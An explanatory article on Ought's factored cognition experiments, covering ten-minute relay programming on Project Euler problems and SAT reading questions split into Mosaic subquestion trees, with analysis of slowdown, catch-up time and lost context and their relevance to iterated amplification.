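# What Ought's factored cognition experiments show about splitting research into short tasks

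## What Ought set out to test

Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit, studied from 2018 to 2020 whether groups of people can answer hard questions when each member has only a few minutes or sees only a small part of the problem. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded it to find ways of using machine learning to help people think. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a $525,000 grant to the new organization because it considered Ought's research an important and neglected approach to AI safety (*Ought — General Support (2018)*, 2018).

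Ought used the term "factored cognition" for solving a hard problem through many small, mostly independent pieces of thinking by workers who do not see the whole. In mid-2018 Ought reported that it had run no serious experiments yet, only informal ones with a single user. Over the next year and a half, it ran experiments in which programmers passed problems along every ten minutes, small groups split reading questions into trees of subquestions, and people judged arguments one step at a time. Ought (2018) called the early rounds "exploratory experiments". Staff ran them to refine their methods and build intuition, and did not expect substantial evidence for or against the idea. By 2022 Ought was applying the same definition to language models, in a tutorial chapter titled *Factored Cognition*. In September 2023 Ought (2023) announced that it had spun off most of its staff into Elicit, a company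 that builds AI tools for research, and expected to do little itself for some years.

### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, opens with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer. You can look up facts, do some calculations and weigh a few considerations. But if someone asks what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like, and you have never heard of that branch of physics, you will probably run out of time before you learn enough to answer.

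Now suppose you can give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself during those 15 minutes. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has only 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that you see every answer as soon as you ask for it. Ought calls this one step of amplification. In the next step, every copy gets 100 assistants of its own, and so on.

One layer of assistants supplies 25 hours of thinking. Two layers supply 2,525 hours, more than a full working year, and three supply about 250,000, well over a century of full-time work. Adding layers doesn't increase how much any single copy can take in, because each one, including you at the top, has only 15 minutes. So if the group still can't answer the physics question, a shortage of labor is an unlikely explanation, and the setup rules out a weak or lazy colleague. Ought's real participants made for a rougher test because they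 worked at human speed, differed in skill and in many cases did not know each other.

### The hypothesis

The strongest form of the factored cognition hypothesis is that any cognitive task can be split recursively into self-contained, interpretable subtasks, each small enough for one person to finish in about ten minutes. The exact limit matters less than its being short, and Ought used 15 minutes in Stuhlmüller's talk *Factored Cognition* (2018), ten in the programming experiments, and 90 seconds in most of the early question trees. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, their write-up of the programming experiments, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) asked only whether complex cognitive tasks, rather than all cognitive tasks, can be solved this way. They gave no time limit and said that even this was a loose formulation.

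A cognitive task here is one whose goal is to provide information or answer a question, such as solving a math problem, analyzing a dataset or summarizing a story. "Recursively" means that if a subtask is still too big, the person who receives it may split it again. "Interpretable" means, roughly, that a person can read and understand the subtask.

Goldhaber and Evans call a subtask "self-contained" if someone can solve it without knowing the broader task, which is a demanding requirement. If the task is a hard physics problem, a person who has never seen that problem, and may not even know that physics is involved, must be able to do the subtask. Evaluating an integral would qualify. Deciding whether a force of a certain size is plausible for this apparatus would qualify only if the question described the apparatus, and the question would then take longer to read.

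In a strict test of factored cognition, people work without knowing the overall goal or having time to become good at the subject. This differs from familiar ways of splitting up work. Goldhaber and Evans give the example of an electric car, which a company divides into engine, battery, steering and safety tests, and then divides further, until the person at the end may have only a limited idea of how their part relates to the car. But a battery engineer still knows that the company is making a car, can ask a colleague how much room there is under the floor, and has spent years learning about batteries. Wikipedia seems closer to Ought's setup because an editor may contribute two minutes at a time, but that editor can read the whole article, knows what an encyclopedia is for, and may return to the same subject for a decade.

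Losing the time may well hurt more. Stuhlmüller singled out a problem from halfway through a math textbook as particularly challenging for this way of working. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and built up concepts and rules of thumb, much of it never put into words. A group whose members get 15 minutes each has to replace all of that with something explicit and written down, and Stuhlmüller said he was not entirely sure how. Several of the challenge problems Ought planned to use posed the same difficulty. One was the kind of puzzle that people give up on at night and solve in the shower the next morning. Another was checking a politician's claim, where people seem to weigh evidence by methods they find hard to put into words.

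After its early internal experiments, Ought wanted a mostly stable group of participants who could get better at splitting questions, even though nobody could get to know any particular question well.

### Why alignment researchers cared

Interest in this awkward way of working came from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Training a model to reason as careful people do requires examples, and it is much easier to record thousands of ten-minute pieces of human thinking than a handful of ten-year careers. Once a model can imitate the short pieces, many copies of it can work together on a question too big for one. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a training method, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person takes a question, gives subquestions to copies of the current model, and combines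 their replies into an answer. The model then trains on the question and the combined answer until it can produce alone roughly what the person and the copies produced together. The cycle repeats with copies of the improved model. Stuhlmüller hoped that a system developed from steps people endorse would be easier to trust than one trained only on results, but thought this was far from guaranteed.

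All of this assumes that people can do the splitting. Christiano and colleagues got their training loop to work on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, but a hand-written program did the splitting in every case. They said their results did not show whether humans can break up interesting real-world tasks. Ought, which had Paul Christiano on its board, tested this with people.

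### What splitting costs

The simplest measure of the extra working time is slowdown, which is the group's total working time divided by the time one person would need for the same problem. If a programmer working alone would need an hour, and 18 people spend ten minutes each, the group has used three hours and the slowdown is 3. The slowdown is the same if all 18 work at once and finish in ten minutes, because their total working time is still three hours.

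Much of the slowdown probably comes from catch-up time, the time a worker spends understanding the problem and earlier work before adding anything. Goldhaber and Evans warned that, on a complex task, reading and understanding the description alone might take ten minutes. One of their players commented under the post that it was like returning to your own half-finished project without good notes and having to work out what had happened. Workers also need handover time to prepare notes for whoever comes next.

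Some rough arithmetic shows why short sessions are so exposed. Suppose a session lasts L minutes, of which c go on catching up and h on handing over. That leaves L − c − h minutes for the problem itself. If those minutes are as productive as a lone worker's, and the group wastes nothing else, then

slowdown ≈ L / (L − c − h).

In an invented example with three minutes of catch-up and two of handover, a ten-minute session has a slowdown of 2 and an hour-long session about 1.1. If catch-up takes seven minutes, the slowdown rises to 10 for the ten-minute session but only to about 1.2 for the hour-long one. At eight minutes, the ten-minute session has no time left for the problem. Real catch-up time is unlikely to stay constant, since notes tend to accumulate as more people contribute.

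Lost context is information that a worker needs to do a subtask correctly but doesn't receive. It tends to cause wrong answers, rather than the delays caused by catch-up time. For example, a worker might add up a column of sales figures without knowing that a separate column lists the returns. The addition would be correct, but the worker would pass on the wrong number, and the person who receives it may have no way to notice. Sending more background with each subtask could help, but everyone who reads it would need more catch-up time, and ten-minute sessions leave very little room for that.

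Splitting up work also creates coordination cost, the effort spent on assigning, scheduling, explaining and combining pieces of work rather than on the problem. Ought's staff had expected a human manager to hand out the work in their question-tree experiments, but they found early on that the job was harder than they had thought and built an automatic scheduler. It kept two people from working on the same piece at once, spread effort evenly across the main questions, and made sure subquestions were finished before the questions that depended on them. Participants also needed shared norms, such as whether to spend or give back a time budget they could not use well on their part of the tree. By the end of 2018 Ought had collected proposals for such norms but had no set that everyone endorsed and followed. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (Straub, Tsvetkova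 and Yasseri, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion, from research that used an educational platform on the citizen-science site Zooniverse.

### Whether it works and whether it pays

A lot of confusion about Ought's experiments comes from mixing up the question of whether people can split a given task at all with the question of whether, if they can, the result is worth the effort.

In one sense, it is trivially possible to split research into short tasks. Stuhlmüller pointed out that a system of questions and subquestions can run any algorithm, in the way that a chain of people who each add one number can sum a list of any length. So when a group fails, it is because people working in short sessions did not come up with the right procedure, not because the framework could not run it. Finding a good split is itself hard thinking, and under Ought's rules it too has to happen in pieces, for instance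 when someone asks "What approach should we take?" as a subquestion. For some tasks this may be the hardest part. Stuhlmüller considered splitting up the comprehension of a single sentence so that nobody involved needs to know the language, and judged that getting the split right would be substantially harder than understanding the sentence.

The alignment researchers were not much concerned with efficiency. Christiano and colleagues only needed collaboration between copies of a model to help "at all". If ten copies working together do 10 percent better than one, the model still has something to learn from. Stuhlmüller accepted trees too large for anyone ever to run in full, because a trained model would eventually stand in for the whole tree. This relies on the model learning to imitate the tree faithfully, which he expected to be difficult in some domains. Stuhlmüller's two questions for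 Ought reflect these priorities, since neither is about how many hours of human labor the method uses. Can factored cognition match one person working over time, on essentially all important tasks? If so, can it beat other systematic approaches, given a large enough budget?

Volunteers who want to do research together in short sessions have almost the opposite needs. They need only their own task to split, rather than every important task. But a 20-fold slowdown, which an alignment researcher might accept, means that 20 people spend an evening on what one of them could have done alone in the same time. Stuhlmüller had such uses in mind, and in later notes on the talk described factored cognition as a research question rather than an approach to alignment on its own, but mentioned tools for delegating cognitive work to other people as a reason to care about it anyway.

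The two questions overlap when catching up and handing over fill the whole session, because the group then makes no progress and could not finish however long it continued. The result looks the same as that of a group that was making progress and needed another hour. Ought's relay players solved only four of the 40 programming problems they started, and the result alone doesn't show which of the two happened with the other 36.

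## Programming problems passed on every ten minutes

Ought got the idea for its relay from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the iterated amplification paper. In 2017 Shlegeris had been reading Christiano's blog and thought that its ideas about getting strong reasoning out of many weaker workers would make a good game, which he called relay programming. Someone picks a hard programming problem and emails it to the first player, who has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. New players keep taking over until one of them solves it.

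Shlegeris took his example from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. The digits of 41063625, which is 345 cubed, can be arranged to make three cubes, including the original. The puzzle asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to make exactly five. Shlegeris chose it because he didn't know how to solve it. He doubted that he would get far in ten minutes, but was 75 percent confident that he could solve it in five hours.

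A player in that position can still use the ten minutes to plan. Shlegeris imagined the email starting with a stack of tasks, with each new player taking the first one. The first player might think of approaches A, B and C, and leave a task for each, asking someone to look into it and summarize how promising it is. A fourth task would be to read the three summaries and pursue the best approach, with instructions for what to do if it failed. Players could look into one approach without understanding the others, and would need only the summaries to choose between them. If the stack ran out and nobody knew how to go on, the next player would sum up what the group had learned and try something new.

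Shlegeris wanted to know how much slower this would be than working alone, and how the slowdown would vary with the length of each turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns seemed quite a bit easier. He also expected the slowdown to depend on the kind of work. He guessed that building the visible part of an app might take less than twice as long in ten-minute turns, because the steps come in an obvious order and each person can improve the last person's code without knowing much else. But he thought no number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into good idiomatic French in ten-minute turns, with internet access but no translation tools. He conceded that the example was unfair, since the translation would take him a long time under any rules.

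### A forecast made before anyone played

Before anyone had played a relay game, the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah predicted in a Facebook comment that the cubes problem would take a relay more than 50 times as long as one person. If one person needs five hours, the relay would need more than 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns. His reason was that explaining things is hard, even between two copies of himself when only one knows the answer, and much harder between different people. His intuition was that the group would never finish unless one player was an expert who could solve the whole problem in a single turn. He thought this intuition had to be wrong somewhere, because players would develop clever strategies that he was failing to imagine, but he expected those strategies to take a long time to appear.

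He said a 45-minute problem seemed "much more doable" because a player should be able to explain an approach to it in less than ten minutes. He was quite uncertain about the slowdown on such a problem and gave no figure. He found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore everything the first four had written, work out the answer from the problem statement, and leave instructions for later players to turn into code.

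### How the game worked

Ben Goldhaber, a contractor for Ought, wrote the software and ran the games from September to November 2018. All the problems came from Project Euler, a website that can check answers automatically. A player picked a problem from a dashboard and had ten minutes to work on it, with a shared Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The first player started with only the problem statement. The next player, who had not seen any of the work before, took over the document and the editor. A game ended when someone computed the correct answer.

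One of the simpler problems asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are more than 190 million, so listing them one by one is a poor way to count them. A better program works out the answers for small totals first and uses them to find the answers for larger ones. In a relay, one person may see this and another may have to code it. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes, depending on the problem.

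The game was looser than factored cognition as Ought defined it. Every player could read the whole problem, and no rule required anyone to split it into self-contained subtasks. Ought was already testing one structure with its question-tree software, Mosaic, and wanted to see what structures people would come up with on their own. The time limit was meant to get players to divide the problem without such a rule, because a player who needs most of a turn for reading can contribute only by doing a piece that an earlier player has prepared.

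Every turn lasted ten minutes, so the results can't show how slowdown depends on turn length, which was Shlegeris's question. Looking back on his forecast, Shah said he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns, which Ought did not try, even on somewhat harder problems.

### Four solutions in 48 hours

Ought's first report, from December 2018, counted 98 people who had signed up and 281 attempts on 40 problems. Each attempt was one ten-minute turn, for a total of about 47 hours. Goldhaber and Evans's 2020 write-up gave 103 volunteers and 48 hours, so its figures may include a few more players. Both reports say the players solved four problems. The first counts 25 problems with at least five attempts, and the second counts 25 with chains of more than five people.

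The volunteers took an average of seven turns per problem, though one problem took 41, about a seventh of the total. Seven turns, or 70 minutes, is within the range that Goldhaber and Evans gave for one person working alone, so many games stopped at a point where a single programmer might not have finished either.

Shah reposted his forecast years later, during an argument about whether splitting up problems can work, and said that he had anticipated Ought's results. John Wentworth, who was arguing the skeptical side, congratulated him on a correct prediction. That seems too generous for the part about the cubes problem. Shah had in mind a problem that takes one person five hours, while Ought's problems took 90 minutes at most. He predicted that the cubes problem would take more than 50 times as long when split up, or over 250 hours. Nobody tested that figure, and the experiment could not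 have confirmed it, because all its problems together used only 48 hours of volunteer time, less than a fifth of 250.

The experiments did test Shah's view of shorter problems, and he was about right. Players could solve some of them, but not always in the way he had pictured. On a problem called *Prize Strings*, players built quickly on one another's work and had the correct answer after three attempts. A participant had told Wentworth something closer to Shah's picture, in which one person would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem alone.

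### Relay times and solo times

Goldhaber and Evans listed ten of the 40 problems in a table, with the total relay time for each and an estimate of how long one person would need. On the four that players solved, the relay took between 1.1 and 2.3 times the estimated solo time, a surprisingly small increase for people who had mostly never worked this way before. Across all ten, however, the players spent 24.5 hours and solved four, while one person was estimated to need about 6.6 hours to solve them all.

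The six failed games give only a lower bound on the slowdown, because they have no finishing time. In the game with 41 players, the group spent six hours and 50 minutes if everyone used the full ten minutes. If one person would have needed 90 minutes, the top of the range, the slowdown had already passed 4.5 when the game stopped. The final figure could have been slightly or many times higher, and the players might never have finished.

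The same goes for the ten problems as a group. Dividing 24.5 hours by 6.6 gives 3.7, so the overall slowdown would have been higher than 3.7 if the players had carried on until they had all ten answers, though no upper limit can be calculated from the data.

This also makes the low slowdowns for the solved problems less impressive. Most games ran for only a handful of turns, so a problem that needed six times the solo time would usually have run out of players and counted as a failure. The solved problems are therefore mainly ones where the slowdown was small. If players had finished every problem, the typical slowdown would almost certainly have been higher than 1.1 to 2.3.

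Counting hours per answer has the opposite fault: it overstates the slowdown, because it includes the time spent on unsolved problems but ignores any progress players made on them. Players solved four of these ten problems and failed on six, spending an average of six hours per answer. That is about nine times the 40 minutes one person would need per problem on average.

The other 30 problems, all unsolved, got about 45 minutes each from the rest of the 48 hours. One person might easily need that long to solve one of these problems, so a relay could finish in the same time only if the players lost almost nothing in the handovers. Four out of 40 is therefore a misleading success rate. Four out of ten is somewhat fairer, since those problems got almost two and a half hours of work each, but Goldhaber and Evans selected that subset.

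### Easy problems and hard ones

Project Euler publishes how many of its users have solved each problem, which gives a rough idea of difficulty. The table below covers the four problems that the relay players solved and four that they didn't.

| Problem | People who have solved it on the site | Result in the relay |
|---|---:|---|
| Counting Summations | 35,221 | Solved |
| Reversible Numbers | 20,107 | Solved |
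| Palindromic Sums | 16,731 | Solved |
| Prize Strings | 8,807 | Solved; correct answer after three attempts |
| Step Numbers | 4,485 | Unsolved after a chain of 41 players |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 2,348 | Unsolved after 13 attempts; answer very slightly off |
| Prime Triples and Geometric Sequences | 2,174 | Unsolved; players spent some turns tidying notes |
| Empty Chairs | 1,059 | Unsolved; seven people made significant progress |

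Of the ten problems that Goldhaber and Evans timed, the four that the relay players solved each have at least 8,807 solvers on Project Euler, while the other six each have at most 4,485. Solver counts are a crude measure of difficulty, because many users start at the beginning of the list and older problems have had more time to attract people. But *Step Numbers* appeared three months before *Prize Strings* and has about half as many solvers, so age alone can't explain the differences.

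The players seem to have solved the easy problems. The relay could explain why they failed at the hard ones, since a hard problem involves more ideas and each may have to survive several handovers. But weak programmers also fail at hard problems when they work alone with plenty of time. Ought would have needed solo attempts by the same people to distinguish these explanations.

For similar reasons, Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than ordinary solo work on these problems. The solo times in their table are estimates. A rigorous comparison would randomly assign programmers from one pool to work on the same problems alone or in relay, and let both groups work until they finished. It would also have to run long enough for relay players to get good at the game, since Goldhaber and Evans thought practice might improve relay results.

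Two of the failures came close. On *A Scoop of Blancmange*, a problem about finding an area under a wavy curve, the players' answer was off by 0.00000001. The site requires eight decimal places, so only the last digit was wrong. A rounding error or a slightly coarse approximation could cause that, and the group had clearly understood the problem. *Empty Chairs*, a probability problem about knights who choose seats at random around a table, relies heavily on mathematics, and the saved versions of the notes and code show successive players improving the solution. If its seven contributors took one turn each, they had a total of 70 minutes, less than a single person would need for some of these problems.

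### Ten pages of notes

The player who compared the relay to returning to a half-finished project said that on some problems it was possible to understand the question quickly and follow what others had done. On others, the turn began with a ten-page Google document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes, leaving no time even to restate the problem more clearly for the next person. The player remembered a lot of pressure at the start of each turn to figure out what was going on.

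A player adding to such a document who finds that an approach fails has learned something useful and naturally writes it down. After a dozen players have done this, the notes contain more information but are nearly useless to someone with ten minutes. Goldhaber and Evans had the impression that the document became messy in several games and probably made it hard for newcomers to get oriented. Very short notes can also cause problems. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), eight AI agents worked in a row, and each could leave only a 300-character note for the next. The chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of the benefit that an agent got from having its full history.

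Afterward, Goldhaber wanted better software for this. A player who opens a huge document with little context doesn't know where to look, so Goldhaber wanted the previous player to be able to show only what the next one needed. He mentioned outlining programs as a model because they let a writer hide details under a bullet point and a reader open each point separately. A Google document shows every player the full text on one long page.

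### A bug that outlived 41 players

The longest relay shows how one small mistake can waste hours of work. In Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, a step number is a number whose neighboring digits always differ by one, such as 45656. The problem is to count the step numbers below 10<sup>40</sup> that contain every digit from 0 to 9.

There are far too many step numbers of that size to list. The players' program used a bitmask, a row of yes-or-no marks for the ten digits, to track which digits a number had used so far. This is sensible because a program can then extend all numbers with the same length, last digit and marks at once. But one line of the code wrongly marked the first digit of each new number as unused. The mistake was still there when the last of the 41 players finished, and Goldhaber and Evans thought it had probably contributed to the failure.

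This bug is unusually well hidden. If the rest of the program was right, it affected only numbers that start with 9 and never return to it. A number that starts with 4, for example, must reach both 0 and 9 to contain every digit, and since it moves by only one at a time, it must pass through 4 again on the way from one to the other. The code then marks the 4 correctly. The same is true of any first digit from 1 to 8, and no number starts with 0. The total would be somewhat too low but would look reasonable. The website would reject it, and the players would know that something was wrong but not whether the mistake was in the mathematics or the code.

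Goldhaber and Evans attributed the bug's survival to the problem's size and complexity, which made the mistake hard to find in ten minutes. The player who commented made a similar point, that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program. Each new player had to learn both from scratch before looking for the bug. Forty-one players worked on the problem for nearly seven hours in total, but each had only ten minutes, so nobody could spend an hour reading the code line by line.

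A small test would have caught the bug. The only ten-digit step number that contains all ten digits is 9876543210, because counting upward would mean starting with 0. A correct program should therefore find exactly one such number below 10<sup>10</sup>, but with the bug it would find none. A player can do this check by hand in a few minutes, without reading the code, and pass on the result in one sentence.

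Project Euler's page doesn't supply such a test. It gives 45656 as an example of a step number but no answer to a smaller version of the problem. The page for *Prize Strings*, which asks how many 30-day attendance records would earn a pupil a prize, does include the answer for four days, so from the first turn players could check their code against a known result. With only two problems to compare, this may be a coincidence, but it fits Ought's advice after the first rounds to create tests for each part of a problem.

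A player who opens a program that a dozen others have worked on will also tend to assume that the basic parts are right. *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of AI coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, warns that a successor may likewise rely too much on a predecessor's interpretation.

### What players did about it

Players began to deal with the clutter without instructions from Ought. In early rounds, some labeled their notes with square brackets or struck out text that no longer mattered, so the next person could quickly see what to read and what to skip. Goldhaber said that his first games were free-form, and that he would push the problem as far as he could and leave haphazard notes. Over time, the players developed a shorthand and some shared strategies.

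The notes on *Prime Triples and Geometric Sequences* had become messy partway through the game, and some later players spent whole turns cleaning them up and writing out clear next steps. One reader of the write-up suggested a rule that every so often a player should only organize the notes. A player who starts coding, gets frustrated and only then tidies has already lost part of the turn. The player who had taken part replied that in at least one game people had come up with this plan themselves and written it into the document.

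Tidying the document takes a full ten-minute turn. If it saves each later player two minutes of reading, the group needs five more turns to make up the time. At that rate, tidying early in the 41-player chain would have saved far more time than it took, but it would have wasted time on *Prize Strings*, which ended after three turns. Players can't know in advance how long a game will last, although the number of pages in the document is a clue.

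In its first report, Ought similarly suggested that players spend part of each turn planning for the next person, simplifying what that person would see and restating the problem in plainer terms. It also suggested a task list that marked which tasks were ready to start and which still had to be made more concrete, much like the stack Shlegeris had proposed. Ought thought these ideas were reasonable but said it had not yet learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising. The evidence for these ideas is that they seemed to help the people who used them.

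The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step or a list of possible ones. The best example was a problem about prime numbers. The group had worked out that it needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and writing that test took about ten minutes and didn't require understanding the full problem.

A primality test is an almost perfect self-contained subtask. Its purpose fits in one sentence, and it takes a number and returns yes or no. Programmers know standard methods for it. The person who writes it can check it on numbers such as 91, which looks prime but is 7 times 13, and the next person can use it without reading how it works. Goldhaber arrived at a similar general rule for splitting problems. He now thinks first about what each part should return to whoever asked for it, because this makes the part simpler to do and easier to combine with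 others.

But the primality test was useful only because somebody had already understood the problem well enough to see that it was needed. The player said that splitting off independent pieces like this wasn't always possible, and gave searching for bugs as the example.

### Players who were mostly strangers

Ought saw several reasons why its volunteers may have done worse than people working in a relay could. One was inexperience. To do well in a relay, players have to make a small contribution that leaves the next player better off, rather than try to make as much progress as possible. Ought found that players tended to need several attempts to learn this, and few came back often enough. The 281 turns average fewer than three per person who signed up, and the typical volunteer probably took even fewer, since a smaller group did much of the work.

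The players' skill also varied a great deal. Some could not have solved these problems alone even with unlimited time, which made it hard for Ought to tell whether a failure was due to splitting. A weak player can do more damage in a chain than when working alone, because later players inherit the mistakes. But a strong player in a chain can rescue a problem that others have struggled with, so it isn't clear whether the mix of skills helped or hurt the results.

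Players also had trouble working with strangers' code. They couldn't be confident that earlier players hadn't introduced bugs, and sometimes they had. In an ordinary team, a programmer learns whose work to double-check and can ask a colleague what a strange line is for. A relay player had to spend part of the ten minutes checking the code, rewrite it from scratch, or risk building on a mistake.

By the end of 2018, Ought was running relays with small, stable teams to try to remove some of these problems. Goldhaber added a chat where players could discuss strategy and a page where they could see what happened to problems they had worked on. But Ought then paused the relay, and the 2020 write-up covers only the rounds from September to November 2018.

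Goldhaber said afterward that there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question. If groups had found the problems easy, Ought might have held competitions between teams to develop the best strategies. But they didn't, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of problems, the makeup of the teams, the software or something else. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the organization continued experiments on groups of people that year, using Mosaic.

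## Reading questions split into trees of subquestions

Ought's relay players could read the whole problem and organize the work however they liked. Participants in its other experiments could do neither. They used Mosaic, a web app that showed each person one question at a time and little about where it had come from. In late 2018 they used it to answer reading questions, which Ought called factored generation, and from March 2019 to judge other people's answers, which Ought called factored evaluation.

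### What one participant saw

Each participant worked in a workspace, a single node of the tree with a question, room for notes and subquestions, and a place for the reply. Someone who could answer the question replied and was done. Someone who couldn't would ask subquestions, each of which opened a new workspace for another person with the same choices. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a design document from March 2018, uses a multiplication as its example:

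- What is 351 × 5019? Answer: 1,761,669
  - What is 300 × 5019? Answer: 1,505,700
  - What is 50 × 5019? Answer: 250,950
  - What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? Answer: 1,761,669

The person at the top doesn't multiply anything and only has to see that 351 is 300 plus 50 plus 1. Each of the three subquestions is self-contained, so the helpers don't need to know about the larger problem. But if the first helper drops a zero, the total comes out at 406,539, and the tree returns that wrong answer unless the person at the top checks it against a rough estimate.

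Reading questions are harder to pass around because the passage may be too long to copy into every subquestion. The taxonomy's solution is a pointer, a short label that stands for a longer text. The next person can open the pointer to read the text or pass it on unopened. In the invented example below, italics mark the pointers, and sentence 31 reads "The ticket cost a month's wages, and I would have paid two."

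- Why does the writer of *the passage* mention the price of the train ticket: to complain about the railway, or to show how much the trip mattered? Answer: to show how much the trip mattered
  - Which sentence of *the passage* mentions the ticket? Answer: *sentence 31*
    - Does *the first half* mention a ticket? Answer: no
    - Does *the second half* mention a ticket? Answer: yes, in *sentence 31*
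  - Does the writer of *sentence 31* resent the price, or badly want to go? Answer: badly wants to go

The last participant reads one sentence and answers with confidence. If sentence 32 shows that the writer was being sarcastic, the answer is wrong. The person who searched the second half of the passage may well have read sentence 32, but nobody asked them about the tone.

Each workspace also had a time budget, which participants could use themselves or share with subquestions. The original workspace had to wait for the subquestions to be answered, and the taxonomy discusses what its owner should do in the meantime. Stopping the clock would give that person extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the limit. Ought preferred to give the workspace to someone new when the answers came back, even though any thoughts the first person hadn't written down would be lost. Under that rule,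 a tree also has relay-style handovers between people who work on the same question at different times.

Ought's *Networks of Workspaces*, a companion page, describes question trees as difficult when every reply is final, and proposes letting people go back and edit replies. A workspace would start with the answer "I don't know", which later participants would gradually improve. Anyone who had used the old answer would be notified of each change. This makes each person's mistakes less serious, but it also means no piece of work is ever quite finished.

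### Seven one-hour sessions

In the last two months of 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations, so they were not a random sample of the public. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy. All but one session used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. Every session except the last had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

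In the second session, for example, the group worked on five questions, each of which became a tree. Participants discussed what was going wrong in a chat and kept a document of strategies for splitting questions, which grew from one session to the next. In early internal trials, Ought had asked people to limit what they did, for instance by not opening too many pointers. It dropped those rules because they made taking part more complicated, and let people do anything that Mosaic allowed.

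The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought blamed the one-hour limit and thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. It was reluctant to draw conclusions about factored cognition itself, but said tentatively that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." Ought was confident that the same people could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with somewhat more practice and more time per question.

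This confidence is a forecast by the people who ran the sessions, and the sessions don't show whether it is right. The forecast also concerns an easy task, since teenagers answer these questions alone in a few minutes. Ought said that getting this far had taken practice on one particular kind of question, and that the experiments had probably not reached the central difficulty of the problem.

### Six to 24 times as long

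Ought reported that reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when a group split them up. Comparing one hour with 10 minutes gives a ratio of 6, and comparing two hours with 5 minutes gives 24. If the questions that were quick for one person were also quick for the group, the ratio is 12 at both ends of the range. These ratios are minimums because the group times are minimums.

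The report doesn't make clear whether the one to two hours are clock time or everyone's working time added together. Ought blamed the length of the sessions, which suggests clock time, but said that participants needed more "total time", which suggests a sum. If the hours are a sum, the ratio of 6 to 24 is the slowdown. If they are clock time, the slowdown was larger, because several people were working at once. With 7 to 10 people spread evenly over five questions, as might have been the case in the second session, each question would get 1.4 to 2 hours of work per hour of clock time, and the slowdown would be between about 8 and 48.

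Even a slowdown of 6 is well above the 1.1 to 2.3 estimated for the problems that relay players solved. The difference in turn length could easily explain this. At an ordinary reading speed, a 600-word passage takes about two and a half minutes, so nobody could have finished one in a 90-second turn. A person working alone can read the passage once and remember it for every question, but people working in a tree have to read it in pieces, and several of them often have to read the same paragraph because their subquestions depend on it.

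### Characters instead of seconds

The 90-second limit forced people to split questions, but it also made them frantic, and Ought came to suspect that the rush was making the questions harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting text instead of time. Zak Miller, the contractor developing Mosaic, added a setting that capped the number of characters going into and out of each workspace. Ought gave 400 characters as an example.

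That is about 70 words, which most people can read in about 20 seconds. Without a time limit, a participant can think about those words for ten minutes, reword a subquestion until it is clear, and check the reply before sending it, but still can't get to know the passage. A character limit therefore removes the time pressure while keeping the restriction that mattered most to Ought, that nobody sees the whole.

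Switching from a time limit to a character limit also changed what the experiments could show. Under a time limit, people lose time catching up and also lack context, so it can be hard to tell which caused a failure. Catching up takes only seconds under a character limit, so failures are more likely to come from what people couldn't see. This makes it a cleaner test of whether thinking can be split among people who lack the big picture. But it shows much less about what someone can do with ten free minutes, because a person who reads only 400 characters may still spend an hour on them.

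### Managers, norms and oracles

Ought (2018) planned to have a human manager assign workspaces to about five participants, but an automatic scheduler later took over the job, which may have been too fast for a person. If ten people each finish a workspace every 90 seconds, the manager has to assign a new one every nine seconds while tracking which questions are waiting for which answers. In the long run, Ought wanted scheduling to happen within the trees themselves, through questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?"

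Software couldn't supply the norms, though. If one participant hands back unused time and another never does, someone who gives each five minutes can't tell whether a quick reply means the question was easy or the person gave up. Strangers in a one-off session can't learn each other's habits, which is one reason to keep the same people from week to week.

To get around the shortage of time, Ought introduced oracles, who answer selected subquestions directly. Oracles have full background information and no limit on their budget. It is fairly obvious that a group can find the sentence that mentions a train ticket by searching the passage in pieces, so an experimenter learns very little from watching them do it. An oracle can supply that sentence, number 31, while the other participants work on the tone.

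Oracles save a lot of work, but a group that succeeds with an oracle's help has shown only that people can split the remaining parts, assuming they could also have split the parts the oracle answered. Someone has to choose those parts in advance, and a subquestion that looks routine may contain the difficulty the experiment is meant to find. The oracle, who has read everything, will answer it without noticing. A session with an oracle also cannot measure the slowdown for the whole question, because nobody knows how long the group would have needed for the branches the oracle answered.

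### Why Ought turned to judging answers

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants answer questions (factored generation) to having them judge answers (factored evaluation). Ought illustrates the difference with a question that asks for all the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation, a participant lists the nouns, while in factored evaluation, the participant chooses the better of two candidate answers, "dog" and "cat".

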